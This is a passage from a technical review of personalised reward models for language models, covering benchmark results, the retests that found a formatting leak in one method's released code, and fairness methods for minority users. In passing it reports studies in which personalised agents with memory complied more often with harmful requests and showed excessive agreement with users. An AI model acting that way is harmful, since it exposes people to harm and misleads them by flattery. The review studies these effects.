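The best method beat the pooled model by 37 points on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on Reddit TL;DR. Dong and colleagues attribute this order to the "room for personalization", the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of each user's own choices. P-SOUPS has the most room, since on 98% of its comparisons at least 30% of users disagree with the majority, and the pooled model does no better than chance. On Reddit TL;DR, by contrast, all five annotators agree on about half of their comparisons.

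Even on Reddit TL;DR, disagreement among the five annotators wasn't the pooled model's main problem. Their majority vote matched at least 81% of each annotator's choices, but the pooled model predicted only 64% of choices correctly. Predicting the majority's choice perfectly would therefore have raised accuracy by at least 17 points, about four times the gain from personalisation.

A model with parts shared between users also needed enough data to outperform separate models. With 1,000 training comparisons from P-SOUPS, separate models reached 74% and the shared model with user embeddings only 55%. With 10,000, the shared model reached 83% and separate models 79%.

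### One minority user among eight

The table uses per-user results from Dong and colleagues. It compares accuracy for PersonalLLM's minority user, who agrees with a majority vote only 33% of the time, with the average for the other seven users.

| Method | Minority user | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 35% | 77% |
| Separate reward model per user | 71% | 82% |
| Shared model with user embeddings | 57% | 88% |
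| VPL | 35% | 77% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

Separate models doubled the minority user's accuracy. The shared model was the best for the other users, but the minority user's accuracy was 31 points below theirs, compared with 11 points below with separate models. Reversing the pooled model's rankings, a much cruder method, would raise the share of this user's pairs ranked correctly from 35% to 65%.

VPL's accuracy matched the pooled model's to the nearest percentage point for all eight users. Posterior collapse would produce this result, but so could a copying error. GPO did best for the minority user but was right only 46% and 49% of the time for two others, differences that its average accuracy doesn't show.

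Dong and colleagues also tested new PersonalLLM users who supplied 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. GPO reached 83% accuracy with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100, the same as separate models trained on each user's full data. The pooled model scored 74%. Fine-tuning it on the new user's comparisons lowered this to 71% to 73%, and borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user gave 73% to 75%. So 30 comparisons can be enough, but only for a method designed to learn from few examples. These are averages over new users, so they don't show whether unusual users needed more comparisons than typical ones.

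### Losses on safety and reasoning tests

Training on personal preferences can make a reward model worse at judging qualities that everyone needs. Dong and colleagues started with a reward model that already recognised safe and well-reasoned responses. They trained it further on each dataset and retested it on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with agreed answers. They report losses of up to 20%, which they call a "personalization tax". The table shows accuracy on the safety and reasoning tests.

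| Further training on | Separate models, safety | Separate models, reasoning | Pooled model, safety | Pooled model, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 93% | 84% | 87% | 83% |
| PersonalLLM | 88% | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| P-SOUPS | 82% | 77% | 70% | 58% |

The pooled model lost more than the separate models on every dataset, so the loss isn't specific to personalisation. A more likely cause is further training on comparisons that have little to do with safety or reasoning. The pooled model may have lost more because different users' labels contradict each other, while each separate model is trained on only one user's choices. The largest loss for separate models was 20 points, on ordinary conversation after training on P-SOUPS. The researchers tested only reward models, so it is unclear how much less safe a policy trained on these rewards would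 be.

Personalising a language model by giving it information about the user also has drawbacks. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* reports a 2026 test in which dialogue agents with memory were more likely to comply with harmful requests in most categories, even when the memories were harmless. Agents that stored detailed memories became less safe than those that stored abstract ones. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 language models with user profiles and retrieved memories. On average, they did worse on measures of irrelevant personal references (by 46%), narrowed information (42%) and excessive agreement with the user (62%).

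### Retests on real people's choices

Later studies did not reproduce LoRe's 10-point lead over a pooled model on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues retrained the methods on PRISM and tested them on 139 people not in the training data. The pooled model was right on 64.5% of all these people's test comparisons, PReF on 62.7%, PAL on 62.5%, VPL on 60.3%, and two versions of LoRe on 56.5% and 60.3%.

On a subset with one comparison per person, the pooled model scored 77.9% and the best personalised model, PReF, scored 74.3%. The difference is about five choices, so the full test set is stronger evidence. This test is also less favourable to PReF than its original one, because PReF needs several people to judge the same pair, which real PRISM participants almost never did.

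Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found a flaw in LoRe's released code. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could pick the preferred response from its formatting. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the existing reward model LoRe was built on. Correspondence with LoRe's developers indicated that the flaw had affected their published figures. The flaw would also explain why LoRe did equally well for people who were not in its training data, since the formatting was the same for everyone.

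Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether personal weights help on real data, using PRISM and Community Alignment. Their model gives each user the weights w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is common to all users and δ_u is that user's deviation. After fitting the model, they set every δ_u to zero and measured accuracy again. From Community Alignment, which has 15,000 participants in five countries, they used 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each.

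On Community Alignment, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal part gave no gain even for people with at least 250 comparisons. For 60 new users, fitting a personal deviation to between 5 and 50 comparisons never beat the common weights, and with 5 comparisons it reduced accuracy by 1.2 points. The common weights improved on the existing reward model by about 3 points, so training on the data helped, but it captured nothing useful about individuals.

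The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposing preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy on them rose from 54% to 83%. However, their model represents responses using features from a fixed reward model that was trained without regard to individual users. Barreto and colleagues had already found that personal weights on features of this kind add little. PRISM may therefore contain real differences in taste that these features do not capture.

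At least one recent result on real people is positive. *PerSPL* reports higher average accuracy than seven other methods for both known and new users, including on Reddit TL;DR and on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous language models. However, the method's own designers ran the comparison, and it measures only accuracy.

### From reward-model accuracy to policy accuracy

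A reward model can rank finished responses well and still be a poor guide to writing them. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding, a simple form of token-by-token guidance. At each step, the system takes the tokens that the language model considers most likely and adds a multiple of the user's reward to each one's log-probability. It then chooses the token with the highest total. Adding up these totals gives a score for a whole response y of user u:

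s(y|x,u) = Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) + λ·r(y_t | x, y_<t, u)].

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the text before it, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. Policy accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the user's preferred response has the higher s. Unlike reward-model accuracy, which uses r alone, policy accuracy also depends on the language model's tendencies and on how well the reward model scores unfinished text.

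Suppose the preferred response has a log-probability of −60 and a total reward of 4, while the rejected one has −50 and 1. The reward model ranks the pair correctly, but with λ = 1 the scores are −56 and −49, so the guided language model still favours the rejected response. With λ = 4 the scores are −44 and −46, and the ranking is correct. A larger λ also gives more weight to the reward model's mistakes, so it isn't always better.

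The next table shows results for new users on a version of Reddit TL;DR with two kinds of simple stylistic preferences. The reward models had 135 million parameters and guided a language model with 1.7 billion.

| Reward model | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | not tested: cannot guide generation |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Small separate network per user, averaged over tokens | 77.8% | 52.9% |
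| Small separate network per user | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Pooled | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM, a pooled model trained to score single tokens | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Pooled, averaged over tokens | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| Language model without guidance | none | 64.6% |

Rezk and colleagues measured the relationship with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures give the same ranking of methods and −1 if they give opposite rankings. τ was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.08 means the two measures agree on which method is better for 54% of pairs of methods. On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29.

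LoRe is the exception. It had high accuracy on both measures, and its policy accuracy stayed at 81% for all three sizes of language model. Reward guidance can therefore work for individual users, at least when there are only two kinds of preference to learn. In 16 of the 21 pairs of other methods in the table, the method with the more accurate reward model has the lower policy accuracy.

Every other method did worse than the unguided language model, but the comparison isn't quite fair because, by the paper's definitions, the unguided score is an average per token and the guided score is a sum. A sum of log-probabilities becomes more negative with every token, so it favours short responses, and length may decide the preference in this dataset.

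*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and behaviour for ordinary reward models, and showed that equally accurate models could lead to different policies. In personalisation, the link also depends on how the reward model is used. When Barreto and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished responses, greater accuracy led to responses that better met the simulated users' criteria.

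### Writing titles as a particular researcher would

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing responses, so it doesn't test what the guided model writes. Rezk and colleagues therefore built Pref-LaMP, a dataset of abstracts and titles from researchers' own papers. A language model reads an abstract and writes a title, which they compare with the researcher's own title. Their main measure is ROUGE-1, which scores the overlap in individual words from 0 to 100. The training data covered 485 researchers and the test covered 126 new ones, with about 49 comparisons each.

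The table gives ROUGE-1 for four sizes of language model. The in-context versions had eight of the researcher's past comparisons in the prompt, chosen at random or for their similarity to the new abstract.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model or examples | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
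| VPL | 31.0 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| In-context learning, random examples | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| In-context learning, similar examples | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

In-context learning worked best for models with 3 billion parameters or more. At 7 billion, in-context learning with similar examples scored about 3 points higher than the best reward model. Rezk and colleagues recommend that developers use in-context learning, which needs no training, rather than personalised reward models. Smaller models did better with reward guidance, presumably because they make less use of examples.

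LoRe and the pooled model had almost identical scores at every size, although their reward-model accuracies were 66% and 85%. The most likely reason is that both led to nearly the same titles. If so, the experiment mainly shows that this kind of guidance had little effect with either reward model.

The 85% doesn't measure knowledge of anyone's taste, either. Each comparison sets the author's title against the title of a different paper on a similar subject, so a reader can often reject the wrong title from the abstract alone. The pooled model was indeed as accurate as the best personalised one. A method could improve on this test by matching titles to abstracts better, which would not help it to imitate an author's style. The weak relation between accuracy and title quality on Pref-LaMP is therefore poor evidence about reward models that capture personal taste.

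ROUGE-1 has a similar limitation, because the words of a paper's title depend mostly on its subject. In-context examples reveal the author's style, but they also show the language model what research titles look like and supply vocabulary from the author's field. The study didn't test prompts with another researcher's titles, so it is unclear how much of the 3-point gain came from personal taste. Authors may also choose titles to suit a journal or their co-authors, and nobody asked them whether they liked the generated titles.

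Earlier tests of in-context learning gave much less favourable results. In Dong and colleagues' study, a 7-billion-parameter model with three past comparisons in its prompt predicted users' choices no better than chance. In Barreto and colleagues' study, larger models also failed to detect simulated tastes for adverbs and vowels. In these tests, a model had to predict a choice between two responses, whereas Rezk and colleagues asked it to continue a series of examples, which may be easier. Prompts may work well when examples make a taste obvious, but badly when it has to be inferred from many choices.

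The negative findings about reward models come from small models, with at most 0.5 billion parameters, that guided generation token by token. Rezk and colleagues ruled out best-of-n sampling as too slow. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used it on the XRec benchmark, selecting among 64 responses and comparing the selected text with a reference using a measure related to ROUGE-1. A ranking model that knew the user's profile but none of their comparisons did as well as VPL. GPO, which needed labelled comparisons, beat the ranking model by only about half a point on a 100-point scale. So the small benefit from learned preferences isn't confined to token-by-token guidance.

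Rezk and colleagues report only averages over users, so their results can't establish whether personalisation is fair to minorities. A personalised reward model could match the pooled one on average while helping minority users and slightly harming everyone else.

### Circular evaluation

Researchers have sometimes tested reward guidance by using the same reward model to compare guided and unguided responses. Rezk and colleagues repeated this test on Pref-LaMP and obtained win rates of 99.9% for the pooled model and about 96% for one version of LoRe. With the 3-billion-parameter language model, GenARM won 100% of comparisons, but its titles scored 43.3 on ROUGE-1, compared with 44.9 without guidance.

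Such a test is circular because guidance selects text for its high reward. Suppose a reward model gave every response a random score, and a developer used it to pick the best of 16 responses and then to compare that response with a new one. Each of the 17 responses is equally likely to have the highest score, so the selected one would win 94% of the time (16 out of 17), even though the user would gain nothing. A real reward model is right about some things and wrong about others, and strong optimisation selects for its errors as well as for what it gets right.

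On this test, the other version of LoRe won about 74% of comparisons, PReF about 55% and VPL about 50%. At 50%, the guidance didn't raise the reward it was meant to raise, so we can't tell from VPL's poor titles whether its reward model had learned the right preferences.

Using a different judge avoids the circularity, but that judge can still be inaccurate. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict human ratings of personalised responses achieved a correlation of only about 0.3. The best language models did about as well when used as judges. Trained human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and the paper concludes that the judge should ideally be the user for whom the response was personalised. Of the studies covered so far, only the PReF experiment, with 28 volunteers, had participants judge responses personalised to them.

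### Personalized RewardBench

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tried to build a test whose accuracy scores would predict the quality of a policy. They took 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one response that covered these points and one that deliberately avoided them. Human raters scored how well the responses covered the points, giving the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

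The rejected responses were also meant to be good answers in general. The raters scored them between 4.3 and 4.7 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, a little below the preferred responses, which scored about 4.9 or 5.0. The gap was largest for helpfulness, so a reward model may still be able to pick some of the preferred responses by their general quality.

Without any information about the user, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal wishes and ordinary good advice. For example, someone asking about a problem at work may want advice on talking to their supervisor, which many people would find useful. With the user's list of points, the same model was right about 98% of the time. Knowing the user can therefore raise accuracy by more than 20 points on this benchmark,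 much more than on Pref-LaMP. Adding the user's history directly to the prompt usually lowered accuracy, but first using the history to predict the points that mattered often raised it.

Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to steer a small language model, both by choosing the best of 16 responses and by reinforcement learning. A larger language model scored the results against each user's list. The researchers compared the reward models' ranking on the benchmark with the ranking of the resulting policies. They used Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, while two older benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. The new benchmark's advantage over the older two was larger on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking.

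This link is closer than before, but the evidence for it is still weak. A random ordering of only six models would reach a correlation of 0.37 about a quarter of the time and 0.26 about a third of the time. The least accurate reward model, which was right only 54% of the time on average, produced the second-best policy under both methods. All six were also general-purpose reward models with no information about the user, so the experiment doesn't show that more accurate personalised models lead to better personalised behaviour.

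### Choosing a model or an instruction for each user

A provider can also personalise by choosing which language model answers, or by telling a model what the user likes. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated the benefits from about 115,000 votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Their model of users resembles the reward-feature methods, but its features are named qualities such as factual accuracy, length, tables, emoji and links. A response's value depends on these qualities, and users differ in how much they value each one. Most votes can't be traced to a particular person, so the researchers estimated how tastes vary across the population and drew simulated users from that distribution.

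Many users' tastes differed from the average. The average user slightly preferred a response with a table, but 42% preferred the same response without one. About 46% disliked emoji, and 9% preferred shorter responses. Factual accuracy mattered most on average, but the fitted model gave it no weight for 16% of users.

The researchers had ten language models answer 4,916 prompts and compared ways of choosing among the responses. The baseline always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten for the average user. Choosing the best response to each prompt for the average user had a predicted win rate of 54% against this baseline. Choosing with full knowledge of the individual user's tastes raised it to 65%. Some of that gain came from having ten responses to choose from. With ten responses from Gemini alone, the figures were 56% and 61%, so using different models helped only when the user's tastes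 were known.

A real system would have to learn these tastes. In the simulation, 10 comparisons from each user closed 29% of the gap between choosing by prompt alone and choosing with full knowledge of the user. Using 40 comparisons closed 58% of the gap and gave a win rate of 60%, but the system still needed a response from every model before choosing. When it had to choose a model before seeing any responses, 40 comparisons and the prompt together gave a win rate of only 54%.

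Adding instructions to the prompt worked about as well as choosing among models. Fradkin and colleagues turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four plain requests, such as one for concise answers, and added them to Gemini's prompt. The resulting answers had a predicted win rate of 68% for the intended user but 49% for the average user. Combining instructions with a choice among six models raised the win rate to 77%. A developer could therefore learn a person's tastes from comparisons and act on them through a prompt, instead of choosing between reward models and in-context learning.

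Users also rank language models differently in real votes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found that users' own rankings had an average correlation with the overall ranking of only 0.04 under the Bradley-Terry model and 0.43 under Elo ratings. Such a large difference between two similar methods suggests that rankings based on one person's votes are unstable, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably noise.

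The win rates that Fradkin and colleagues report are predictions, and no one voted on the selected or instructed responses. The same fitted preferences both chose the responses and scored them, so the evaluation is partly circular in the way described above. This could matter for links, which account for 42% of the gain from instructions, because the fitted model values a link whether or not it works. If links had no value, the predicted win rate would be 61% for instructions and 64% for choosing among ten models.

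The simulation also assumes that each user's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. The votes are not enough to confirm this, because few can be linked to others by the same person, and those that can mostly come from a single visit. If someone wants a table today and plain text tomorrow, the fitted model treats this as a difference between two users. Past comparisons would then be less useful for predicting what a user wants next than the simulation suggests. Fradkin and colleagues propose following the same users' choices over a longer period to find out how much of the variation lasts.

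## Which users are still modelled badly, and attempted remedies, 2026

Because averages can hide poor results for minority users, Zhao and colleagues measured how well P-RLHF, VPL and GPO performed for each user in two simulated populations where some preferences are much rarer than others. Each user supplied 20 comparisons for training and 20 more for testing.

The first population has 100 PersonalLLM users. The researchers drew each user's weights on the ten reward models from a distribution so uneven that almost every user follows a single model, which makes about ten types of user. A user's support rate is the average share of other users who would agree with that user's choices. The 15% of users with the lowest support rates form the minority.

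The second population has 500 users from the DSP dataset, each of whom prefers one of five writing styles. Of these users, 60% prefer the academic style and 25% the business style. The minority consists of those who prefer the literary, entertainment and plain styles, at 5% each.

The table gives reward-model accuracy. Its last three rows are attempts to help the minority, all of which build on P-RLHF.

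| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Penalty on differences between users | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
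| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL and GPO helped minority users little or not at all, and on PersonalLLM they did worse than the pooled model. GPO had been the best method for the minority user in Dong and colleagues' study, but it was trained on much larger datasets there. P-RLHF helped minorities a great deal but was still less accurate for them than for the majority, by 19 points on PersonalLLM and 9 points on DSP.

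In another of the paper's experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained P-RLHF further on minority users alone, and its accuracy for them rose to 87% on PersonalLLM and 83% on DSP. These users' choices were therefore predictable, but the ordinary training had failed to learn them. This counts against the explanation that rare preferences are simply harder to predict.

### Measures of fairness between users

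Zhao and colleagues summarise the differences between users with three numbers. Here a_u is the reward model's accuracy on user u, ā is the average over N users, and s_u is the user's support rate.

- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a_u divided by ā.
- The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, is Σ_u Σ_v |a_u − a_v| / (2N²ā).
- The support slope is the b in the best-fitting line a_u = c + b·s_u.

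Suppose a model is 90% accurate for eight users with a support rate of 0.8 and 60% accurate for two users with a support rate of 0.2. Across the ten users, accuracy has a coefficient of variation of 0.14, a Gini coefficient of 0.06 and a slope of 0.5 against support rate. The two coefficients would be the same if the badly served users had common preferences, so only the slope shows whether rare preferences are the problem. All three measures would fall to zero if the model became 60% accurate for everybody, although no user would benefit, so they mean little without the accuracies.

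On PersonalLLM, the slope of accuracy for each user against support for that user's choices was 0.77 for the pooled model, 0.52 for P-RLHF and 0.42 for PAFO. At 0.42, expected accuracy is about 4 percentage points lower for a user whose choices have 10 points less support.

The coefficient of variation is less informative here because each user has only 20 test comparisons. If a model were truly 78% accurate for every DSP user, chance alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.12. PAFO's coefficient was 0.13, so most of the remaining variation between its users could be noise.

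### PAFO: group specialists distilled into one model

PAFO (Pareto fairness optimisation) aims for a Pareto improvement, meaning a reward model that is better for at least one group and worse for none. Training has four steps.

1. Train a reward model on everyone's comparisons. It receives a learned user embedding, as in P-RLHF, and a few of the user's past choices. Because common preferences dominate the data, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
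2. Make a copy for each minority group and train it further on that group's comparisons alone.
3. For every training comparison, let the specialist for that user's group act as the teacher, and record the margin by which it prefers one response.
4. Start a new model, the student, from one of the minority specialists chosen at random, and train it on everyone's comparisons and the teachers' margins together.

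The student's loss is

L = α·L_choice + (1 − α)·L_teacher.

L_choice is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. L_teacher is smallest when the student's predicted probability for each pair equals the teacher's. If the literary specialist scores a poem 0.5 higher than the alternative, the student should learn to predict a 62% chance that literary users choose the poem. Training one model to match another's predictions is called distillation. The finished student needs the user's embedding and past choices but no group label, and the developer can discard the specialists.

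The teachers must match the users. When the majority's specialist taught everyone, accuracy for minorities hardly changed from P-RLHF's.

### Do minorities gain without loss to the majority?

Compared with P-RLHF, PAFO raised minority accuracy by about 5 points on both datasets, and majority accuracy by 1.8 points on PersonalLLM and 0.3 on DSP. Compared with the pooled model, it lowered the DSP majority's accuracy by 0.04 points, which is three or four comparisons out of 8,500. The penalty on differences between users got 22 more of that majority's comparisons right than PAFO did. Both differences are too small to mean much, so PAFO appears to have left the DSP majority's accuracy roughly unchanged.

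The minority's gain is well supported on DSP, where it amounts to 72 of 1,500 test comparisons. On PersonalLLM, however, the 15 minority users have only 300 test comparisons between them. PAFO got 14 more of these right than P-RLHF, and 5 more than simply giving minority users extra weight. Zhao and colleagues also tested that simpler method only with small weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3.

These results don't quite establish a Pareto improvement, which by the paper's definition requires that no group loses. On DSP, the paper combines five groups into two averages, so a gain for academic users could mask a loss for business users. PAFO also closed only 29% of the gap between P-RLHF and the minority specialist on PersonalLLM, and 37% on DSP. The specialist isn't a solution either, because its accuracy for the majority fell to 74% and 49% respectively.

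The paper proves that the teachers push the student in a direction close to one that would benefit all groups. The proof assumes that each teacher is at least as confident as the student in the right answer on every comparison, which won't always be true of real teachers.

Using PAFO on real people would also require knowing who belongs to the minority during training. Zhao and colleagues calculated support rates by applying every simulated user's scoring rule to every other user's comparisons. A developer without access to people's scoring rules would need many people to judge the same pairs, or would have to guess the groups from sparse data. The size of the minority seems to matter less, as PAFO beat P-RLHF whether the researchers set it at 10%, 15% or 20%.

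PAFO changes only the reward model, but imbalance can also arise when the policy learns from the rewards. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) modifies a popular algorithm that generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The modified version compares each reward with the average past reward for users with similar preferences, then divides the difference by the typical spread of those users' rewards. A response that beats the average for a hard-to-please group is therefore reinforced, even if its reward is low in absolute terms.

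The method raised accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8% in a test of choosing which of four films a person watched next. These figures are averages over users, so they don't show whether the smaller groups gained. Like PAFO, the method needs group labels or clusters during training.

### Which users a population must contain

With PAFO, a model can learn only what some users' choices reveal. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies what conditions a population must meet for its choices to reveal enough. Rewards have the familiar form λ·φ(x,y), where λ is Kang's symbol for the user weights. Kang measures success by regret, the reward a user loses by getting the response the learned model ranks first instead of the one that is actually best for them.

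Kang's learner repeatedly serves a random user, records which response they choose, and refits the features and everyone's weights. If the users are diverse enough, its total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If they aren't, any learner that stays reasonably close to the reference model has total regret that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring average regret below ε grows only with log(1/ε).

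The diversity condition concerns mistakes in the features. Suppose the learned features of a response differ from the true ones by g. A user with weights λ then gets a reward that is wrong by λ·g, and the average squared error over users is

E[(λ·g)²] = gᵀ·E[λλᵀ]·g.

If this is zero, no user's choices can expose the mistake. Kang requires it to stay above zero for every mistake that would change somebody's best response. The condition holds whenever the matrix E[λλᵀ] has full rank, which means there is no feature, or combination of features, to which every user is indifferent.

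An illustration, with numbers that are not Kang's, shows how little this can mean for a minority. Let there be three features. Every user has a weight of +1 or −1 on each of the first two, with all four combinations equally common. Only 2% of users care about the third, and they give it a weight of 1. If caring about the third feature is unrelated to the other weights and nobody else gives it any weight, then

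E[λλᵀ] = diag(1, 1, 0.02),

a matrix with 1, 1 and 0.02 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It has full rank, so the condition holds. But a mistake about the third feature produces only a fiftieth of the average squared error that an equal mistake about the first would. Of 10,000 comparisons, about 200 come from people whose choices contain any information about it.

Kang's limit on total regret depends on the same signal. The limit is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference in loss between right and wrong models, so if that difference is 50 times smaller, the limit is about 2,500 times larger.

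The theorem assumes finitely many users, choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to more than two options, and a closed, bounded set of possible features and weights. It also assumes that, for every user and almost every prompt, one response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. This is a strong requirement for text, where changing a comma produces a new response that is practically as good.

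These assumptions may even make the diversity condition redundant. Kang uses only the assumptions, not diversity, to prove the result for fixed datasets. The same reasoning seems to rule out a harmful mistake that no user's choices expose. If two models give every user the same rewards, they recommend the same responses, and the fixed margin means that models with nearly the same rewards do too. If that is right, developers would learn more by asking how strong the signal is than by asking whether it exists.

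Kang's simulations also show that fast learning in this sense can take a lot of data. With ten simulated users and ten features, total regret soon levelled off in each of three runs. But the learner made its last recorded mistake after about 103,000 comparisons in one run, 225,000 in another and 380,000 in the third. Even the smallest figure averages more than 10,000 comparisons per user.

### Starting weights that adapt quickly

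Kang's theorem concerns long runs, but most users answer only a few questions, so a system's starting weights matter a lot. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which chooses starting weights that work well after adaptation, instead of using zero or the average user's weights.

The method builds on reward features and user weights, with only two features in the experiments. During training, the system takes a tenth of a user's comparisons and moves the weights one step from a shared starting point to fit them. It then measures the loss on the user's other comparisons with the updated weights, and adjusts both the starting point and the features to reduce that loss. The aim is a starting point from which a single step gives a good model for many different people.

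Cai and colleagues give more weight to users whose preferences are hard to learn. They multiply each user's loss L by the sigmoid σ((L − τ)/0.5), where τ is a threshold that separates the harder half of the users in a training batch from the easier half. If two users have losses of 0.9 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7, their weights are 0.60 and 0.40, so the harder user's loss counts one and a half times as much.

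Unlike PAFO's tests, these used the choices of real people: 1,287 participants in PRISM and 40 Reddit annotators. The tests were repeated with 20 random splits, each keeping half of the people out of training. With the same underlying features, Meta Reward Modeling was 64.9% accurate for new PRISM users, compared with 64.2% for the pooled model. For new Reddit annotators who supplied 50 comparisons each, the figures were 69.0% and 67.8%. The gains are small, but VPL, PAL and LoRe did no better than the pooled model on PRISM.

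The next table shows the effect of removing each part of the method, for new PRISM users.

| Version | All new users | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without the emphasis on hard users | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| Without learned starting weights | 63.1% | 36.1% |

The starting weights contributed more than the emphasis. The emphasis raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users by 0.7 points, about as much as that accuracy varied between random splits.

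An accuracy of 38% is below the 50% that guessing would achieve, but much of the shortfall may be bad luck. PRISM users had about six conversations each, and the researchers kept half of each person's data for testing. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%. The results for the Reddit annotators are more reliable because each had well over a thousand test comparisons, and there too Meta Reward Modeling did best for the worst-served people.

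When Cai and colleagues concentrated training on the hardest 10% of users in each batch instead of the hardest half, accuracy fell even for the worst-served tenth. Some users with high losses probably have rare tastes, but others may just answer inconsistently, and the model learns nothing from training harder on inconsistent answers.

### What equal averages can hide

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) also tested their method on PRISM and checked whether it neglects small groups. P-GenRM is a language model that reads three of a user's past choices, writes a description of what the user seems to want and a list of scoring criteria, and then scores responses by those criteria. The researchers grouped test data with similar descriptions into about 50 clusters, which ranged from 18 to 930 samples.

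Accuracy was 65.32% averaged over samples and 65.21% averaged over clusters, with each cluster counted equally. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model does not favour the majority.

The two averages are linked by a simple formula:

sample average − cluster average = Cov(cluster size, cluster accuracy) / average cluster size.

Equal averages therefore show that larger clusters don't tend to have higher accuracy, but not that all clusters have the same accuracy. Suppose the model is 75% accurate for one large and one small cluster, and 55% accurate for another large and another small one. Both averages are 65%, even though the model serves half of the clusters badly. In the actual data, accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across clusters. Most of that range could be due to chance, because a typical cluster has only 105 samples, which leaves a wide margin of error.

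On the same check, however, a pooled reward model with 70 billion parameters did worse for small clusters. Its accuracy was 63.4% averaged over samples but only 60.6% averaged over clusters.

However, the clusters come from P-GenRM's own descriptions of users. If its description of someone with unusual tastes is wrong, that person ends up in a cluster of people they don't resemble, and the cluster's average hides the model's errors on them. A check against groups defined independently of the model would be more convincing.

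P-GenRM can also borrow from similar users, by scoring a response according to their criteria and combining those scores with scores based on the user's own criteria. Accuracy on PRISM rose to 68.1% with 16 scorings based on the user and 8 based on similar users, but fell to 57.7% with 8 based on similar users and none based on the user. Borrowing works as a supplement to a person's own answers. It probably helps people with rare tastes least, because few others resemble them.

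### Choosing whose answers to collect

The remedies so far work with data a developer already has. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) present welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), a method for choosing which answers to collect. Developers increasingly save money by having a language model predict a person's choices from a profile. These simulated answers are more accurate for some people than for others, so a developer with a limited budget for human answers has to decide whom to ask.

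Each person i has M comparisons, and the simulator gives each one a probability p that the person prefers the first response. The person's utility, U_i, measures how accurate their training labels are. It is one minus the average squared difference between the label and the true choice, where a comparison that the person has answered counts as having no error. WAPA then maximises

J = Σ w_i·h(U_i + 0.5), where h(u) = u^ρ/ρ (or log u if ρ = 0).

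The weight w_i lets the developer prioritise a chosen group. The parameter ρ ≤ 1 sets how much extra attention the method gives to people with inaccurate labels. With ρ = 1 and equal weights, the method maximises average utility. As ρ becomes very negative, the method approaches the rule behind MaxMin-RLHF, which puts the worst-off first, but applies it to label quality instead of a policy's rewards.

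The true choices are unknown before anyone answers, so WAPA estimates the simulator's errors with three other language models. If their average prediction is q, the expected squared error is

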